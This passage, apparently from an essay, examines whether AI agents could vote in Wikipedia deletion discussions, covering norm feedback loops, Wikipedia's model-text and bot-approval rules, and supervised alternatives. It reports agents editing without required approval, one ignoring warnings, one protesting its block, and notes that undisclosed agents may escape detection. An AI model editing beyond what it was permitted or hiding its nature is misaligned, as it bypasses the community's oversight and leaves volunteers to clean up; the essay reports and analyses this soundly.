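Inclusionists would want a ratio higher than three to one, and deletionists would want a lower one. Their old dispute would continue as an argument over this number, but editors could see it and change it.

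The choice also affects how easily the norm can change once many people use agents. Suppose 40% of editors used to favour keeping a certain kind of article, and opinion then shifts so that 60% do. Agents trained on the old discussions cast half the votes. If they follow the old majority, they always vote to delete, so 0.5 × 60% = 30% of all votes are to keep. Retraining the agents on those votes would teach them to keep voting to delete. The old standard would survive indefinitely against the wishes of most editors if agents cast just over a sixth of the votes.

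If the agents reproduce the old spread instead, they vote to keep 40% of the time, and the total comes to 50%. Each retraining raises the total, first to 55%, then to 57.5%, and it gradually approaches the editors' real figure. The norm still changes, but with a delay, which could be much longer if editors start to copy the agents instead of judging for themselves.

Less obviously, agents that follow the written rule could keep it from being updated. If much of the practice that editors see is agents applying the current page, editors have less reason to notice that the page is out of date.

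WikiVault shows that such influence doesn't require many users, since 55 people produced more than a tenth of the new articles in under ten months. If agents' votes had tags like WikiVault's, developers could reduce this influence by leaving those votes out of the training data and regularly comparing the agents with editors who had judged the same articles without seeing an agent's opinion.

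## Whether Wikipedia lets AI agents take part

An agent can influence a norm by voting only if editors let it vote. Between August 2025 and March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted three increasingly broad restrictions on text written by language models. An older policy also requires anyone who runs an automated account to get approval first.

### From careless pages to all article text

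In August 2025, editors added a criterion for speedy deletion, G15, which covers pages that a language model wrote and no human reviewed. Typical evidence is a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a citation to a source that does not exist. The criterion targeted carelessness, since anyone who had checked the page would have removed these errors.

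The next step was a guideline on writing articles with large language models. Its first version, only two sentences long, stated that the models can be useful but "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It followed a request for comment in October, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) dates its adoption to 24 November 2025. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the guideline did not cover new material in existing articles and that many editors saw it as a placeholder.

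Editors approved a much wider version on 20 March 2026, by 40 votes to 2 according to Quartz. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. Within a week, editors had narrowed the permitted improvements to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The ban was still in force in late October, according to International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

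The March guideline also protects people who write like a chatbot. Editors need more than stylistic signs to justify a sanction, and should consider whether the text complies with the content policies.

All this concerns articles, not comments in deletion discussions. But *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, which trains new contributors, reports that editors also bar generative AI from talk page discussions. An agent that posted its own recommendations in deletion discussions would probably meet the same objection, and it would also need approval as a bot.

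### How a bot gets approval

Editors have allowed bots since 2002. In its 2024 wording, Wikipedia's bot policy covers fully automated editing at any speed, and approval normally takes four steps:

1. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that the community wants it done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of task.
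2. Other editors comment and ask questions, as do members of the Bot Approvals Group, a body of technically skilled editors approved by the community.
3. A member of the group usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any damage.
4. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. The policy makes exceptions for a very small number of test edits in a *sandbox*, a page set aside for practice, and for automated edits confined to the operator's own user pages.

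A notability agent would struggle to meet some of the conditions. Unsupervised bots may not make changes that depend on context and would normally need human attention. The policy counts even spelling corrections among these, and deciding whether coverage is significant depends on context far more than correcting spelling does. An operator can get an exception by showing that the bot will produce no false positives, or by persuading the community to accept a certain error rate.

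A bot account counts as an alternative account of its operator, so editors would presumably treat the agent's vote as the operator's own, not as an extra one. Operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. If an editor pointed out that the agent had counted a press release as an independent source, the operator would have to reply and then pass the lesson on to the agent.

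| Activity on the English Wikipedia | Position under these rules |
|---|---|
| Using a model to write or rewrite article text | Prohibited, apart from the two exceptions |
| Using a model to suggest basic copyedits to one's own text | Allowed, with human review |
| Using a model to translate from another Wikipedia | Allowed, under separate guidance |
| Running an agent that edits or votes by itself | Needs approval for the specific task |
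| Making a few automated test edits in a sandbox | Allowed without approval |
| Asking a model to look for sources, then reading them oneself | Not covered by the ban |

Other language editions can be more permissive. The Korean community lets editors translate and draft articles with WikiVault, and regulates its use through tags and a daily limit. The Vietnamese Wikipedia allows bots to create articles, and most of the Cebuano edition was written by Lsjbot, a program that is not a language model. Lsjbot writes mainly about species and geographical features, so people had decided that these classes of subject merited articles before it wrote any. On the English Wikipedia, a bot that creates articles on a large scale needs specific approval, and most of those articles must cite at least one source that could plausibly count towards notability. Even the more permissive editions have not clearly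 let software make the case-by-case judgments that AfD requires.

### An agent that edited without approval

*TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes an account of the same name that began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026. The account created several articles, including "Long Bets", and on 6 March the volunteers who check new pages flagged its writing as AI-generated. It then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and wrote on its user page that it took "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its contributions.

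An editor blocked the agent's account for breaking the rules on bot approval, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*. The wider ban on model-written text came later that month, so editors stopped the agent without it.

The agent could still write on its own discussion page. When an editor asked what it was for, it answered at length and named its supposed operator. It later posted a complaint there citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and editors removed its access to that page too. The operator, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested the agent's protest posts, according to Gizmodo, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

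Jacobs thought that Wikipedia lacked articles on important subjects and that the agent could write them. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent listed three of its articles and added, "I chose them." Choosing subjects requires judging their notability, so editors had a chance to correct the agent's judgment. "Long Bets" has since become a redirect, but the reported exchanges were mostly about what the agent was and who ran it, and contained little that could teach a model how much coverage makes a subject notable.

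One editor also found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code during the dispute, so the editors may have corrected one version of the agent and then dealt with another.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made model-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. Editors were already debating whether their rules were adequate. Some argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" covered agents, but others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace. The bot policy covers fully automated agents regardless of speed, but editors can enforce it only when they recognise an agent. An agent gives them grounds to block it by disclosing what it is, and may go unnoticed if it writes carefully and doesn't disclose.

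On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported a larger case, in which agents that it believes OpenAI operated made unapproved edits to its wikis. Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, where general readers would not see them, though a few changed the settings of a citation tool. Bots need disclosure and community approval, but "none of those approvals were sought in these incidents", according to the Foundation's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. It also reported millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's questions (*Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

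Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were judging which subjects deserved articles. The incident matters because the approval system depends on operators coming forward. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, was concerned about how much effort it took to trace the activity to its source and wants AI companies at least to make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

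### Why editors object

Some objections concern accuracy. Wiki Education warns against pasting chatbot text into Wikipedia because the cited sources often do not support it. A notability agent could make a similar mistake by reporting that a book covers a company in depth when the book only names it.

Checking for such mistakes takes time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. A volunteer can need an hour to check a page that a language model produced in seconds. If an agent commented on about 90 AfD nominations a day and each comment took five minutes to check, volunteers would spend seven and a half hours a day checking them. That might be worthwhile if each comment saved participants more than five minutes of searching, but otherwise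 the volunteers would lose time.

Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March guideline, worried about scale and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

Editors also want someone to be responsible for each contribution. TomWikiAssist's promise to take responsibility meant little, because the agent could not fix its mistakes once blocked and had no evident stake in its reputation. The bot policy makes a bot's operator responsible. The operator's Wikipedia account must be easy to identify, but the operator need not reveal a real name.

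Another objection would remain even if the agent were accurate and its operator reliable. Barkeep49, an experienced editor, told Adair, "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans."

### The case for supervised help

The Wikimedia Foundation takes a more favourable view of AI as an assistant. Bjork-James (2026) reports in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* that the Foundation has decided to use AI to support editors and readers, not to generate content. Nguyen, a reporter for The Verge, describes the aim as reducing volunteers' workload so that they can concentrate on quality. That workload includes tens of thousands of articles waiting for someone to assess their notability.

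The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, but it depends on volunteers' cooperation. In June 2025 it halted a test of AI-written article summaries after editors objected strongly.

Jimmy Wales took a similar position in June 2026, after his own trial of ChatGPT's advice on drafts had gone badly. He told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he thought agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Wiki Education encourages editors to use AI to find gaps in articles and locate sources. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models also accepts that they have uses other than writing content.

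Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that Jacobs wanted more than this and thought the community was refusing to face the issue. But the editor David Lovett told Adair that the March rule was not strict enough.

More reliable models would weaken Wales's objection but not Barkeep49's. Both objections apply less to agents that help with research than to agents that write or vote, because a person still decides what to do with the results.

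### Learning the norm from outside

A human newcomer can start editing without first proving competence, and other editors correct the mistakes afterwards. A bot's operator has to show in advance that the bot "carefully adheres to relevant policies and guidelines". But much of the notability norm is unwritten, and people learn it by taking part and being corrected. Editors therefore keep an agent out partly because it has not learned the norm, and while it is kept out it cannot learn the norm the way people usually do.

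The difference in treatment is reasonable. One person makes mistakes at a human pace and may contribute for years after editors help them, while an operator can run many copies of an agent and abandon them all the next day. Learning the norm would also resolve only some of the objections, because even an agent with excellent judgment would need an operator to take responsibility for it and would not be human.

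Developers can have an agent practise on closed discussions without anyone's permission, because it only reads them and doesn't edit Wikipedia. They should use Wikipedia's downloadable database copies, since the bot policy forbids bots from collecting large parts of the site page by page. Nobody replies to the agent in this kind of practice, so if it finds a book that the participants in an old discussion missed, the archive cannot show whether they would have accepted it.

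An agent that advises human editors can get such a reply. An editor preparing to comment on the Wrenholt Clock Museum could ask the agent to search for sources. The editor could then read what it found, reject the magazine article by a museum volunteer and tell the agent why. The editor would write the comment and take responsibility for it. The agent would learn what that editor accepts, which may differ from what the community accepts, so developers would need corrections from many people.

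Advice from one widely used agent could also make the participants' judgments less independent. Suppose each of five editors has a 20% chance of missing an important book. If they search separately, and their chances of missing it are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

Suppose five editors search independently for a book, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that all five miss it is about 3 in 10,000. If they all rely on the same agent, and it also has a 20% chance of missing the book, they will all miss it one time in five. Editors should therefore disclose when they have used an agent, and some of them should search without it.

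Under the bot policy, an operator could get more direct feedback by publishing the agent's assessments on the operator's own user pages and inviting editors to comment. This needs no prior approval if the edits are not disruptive. The operator could wait until each discussion had closed before publishing, to avoid influencing it. However, editors might have little reason to visit the pages, and those who did would probably be more interested in AI than the average editor.

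The operator could instead request a trial at AfD itself. ClueBot NG is a precedent for letting a trained model make some judgments alone. It has used a neural network to identify likely vandalism since 2010, and the policy allows such bots if the community accepts their rate of false positives. But an agent's mistakes at AfD would be harder to measure, because editors often disagree about notability, while they mostly agree on what vandalism is. The mistakes would also be harder to undo, because a wrongly deleted article disappears from public view, while anyone can quickly undo a mistaken revert.

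A narrower task would have a better chance of approval. For a sample of 50 nominations, an agent could post a short list of sources without making a recommendation. The list would give page numbers and any known connection between a source and the subject. Participants could mark which sources they accepted. This would show whether the agent's searches helped, and the agent would get corrections from several editors on the same source. The community would still have to agree to the trial, which is uncertain under the present restrictions.

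### Accuracy and the right to judge

Even if the trial went well and a later version of the agent agreed with experienced editors as often as they agreed with one another, some editors could still object to its voting. They could argue that Wikipedia's members should decide what belongs in the encyclopedia. Similarly, a perfectly accurate opinion poll would not justify replacing an election, because an election also gives voters control over the result.

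The comparison is imperfect because closers are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes. If an agent finds two solid chapters about a bridge, they are as good evidence as if a person had found them. Ignoring them because a program supplied the references would make the encyclopedia worse without protecting anyone's right to judge.

The objection is much stronger when the evidence is known and editors disagree over whether it is enough, because each vote then helps decide what "significant coverage" will mean. Editors have a claim to make that choice because they will have to maintain the article and apply the same standard to other subjects. They can also persuade one another to change the standard. If a program only reproduces editors' past choices, it is not taking part in the next one on their behalf.

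An advocate for agents could reply that AfD represents editors badly because a few regulars dominate it. An agent trained on a broader panel might come closer to what editors as a whole think. That would help the editor closing a discussion, especially one with only two or three participants. But the problem of consent would remain if the agent voted on the panel's behalf.

Under this view, the community could still decide to count an agent's vote, perhaps only on certain subjects and with a person able to withdraw it, just as it already lets bots undo vandalism. Members would have chosen to share the decision and could change their minds later. An operator asking for this could cite the agent's accuracy, but would also have to explain why members should want its vote if they could have its evidence without the vote.
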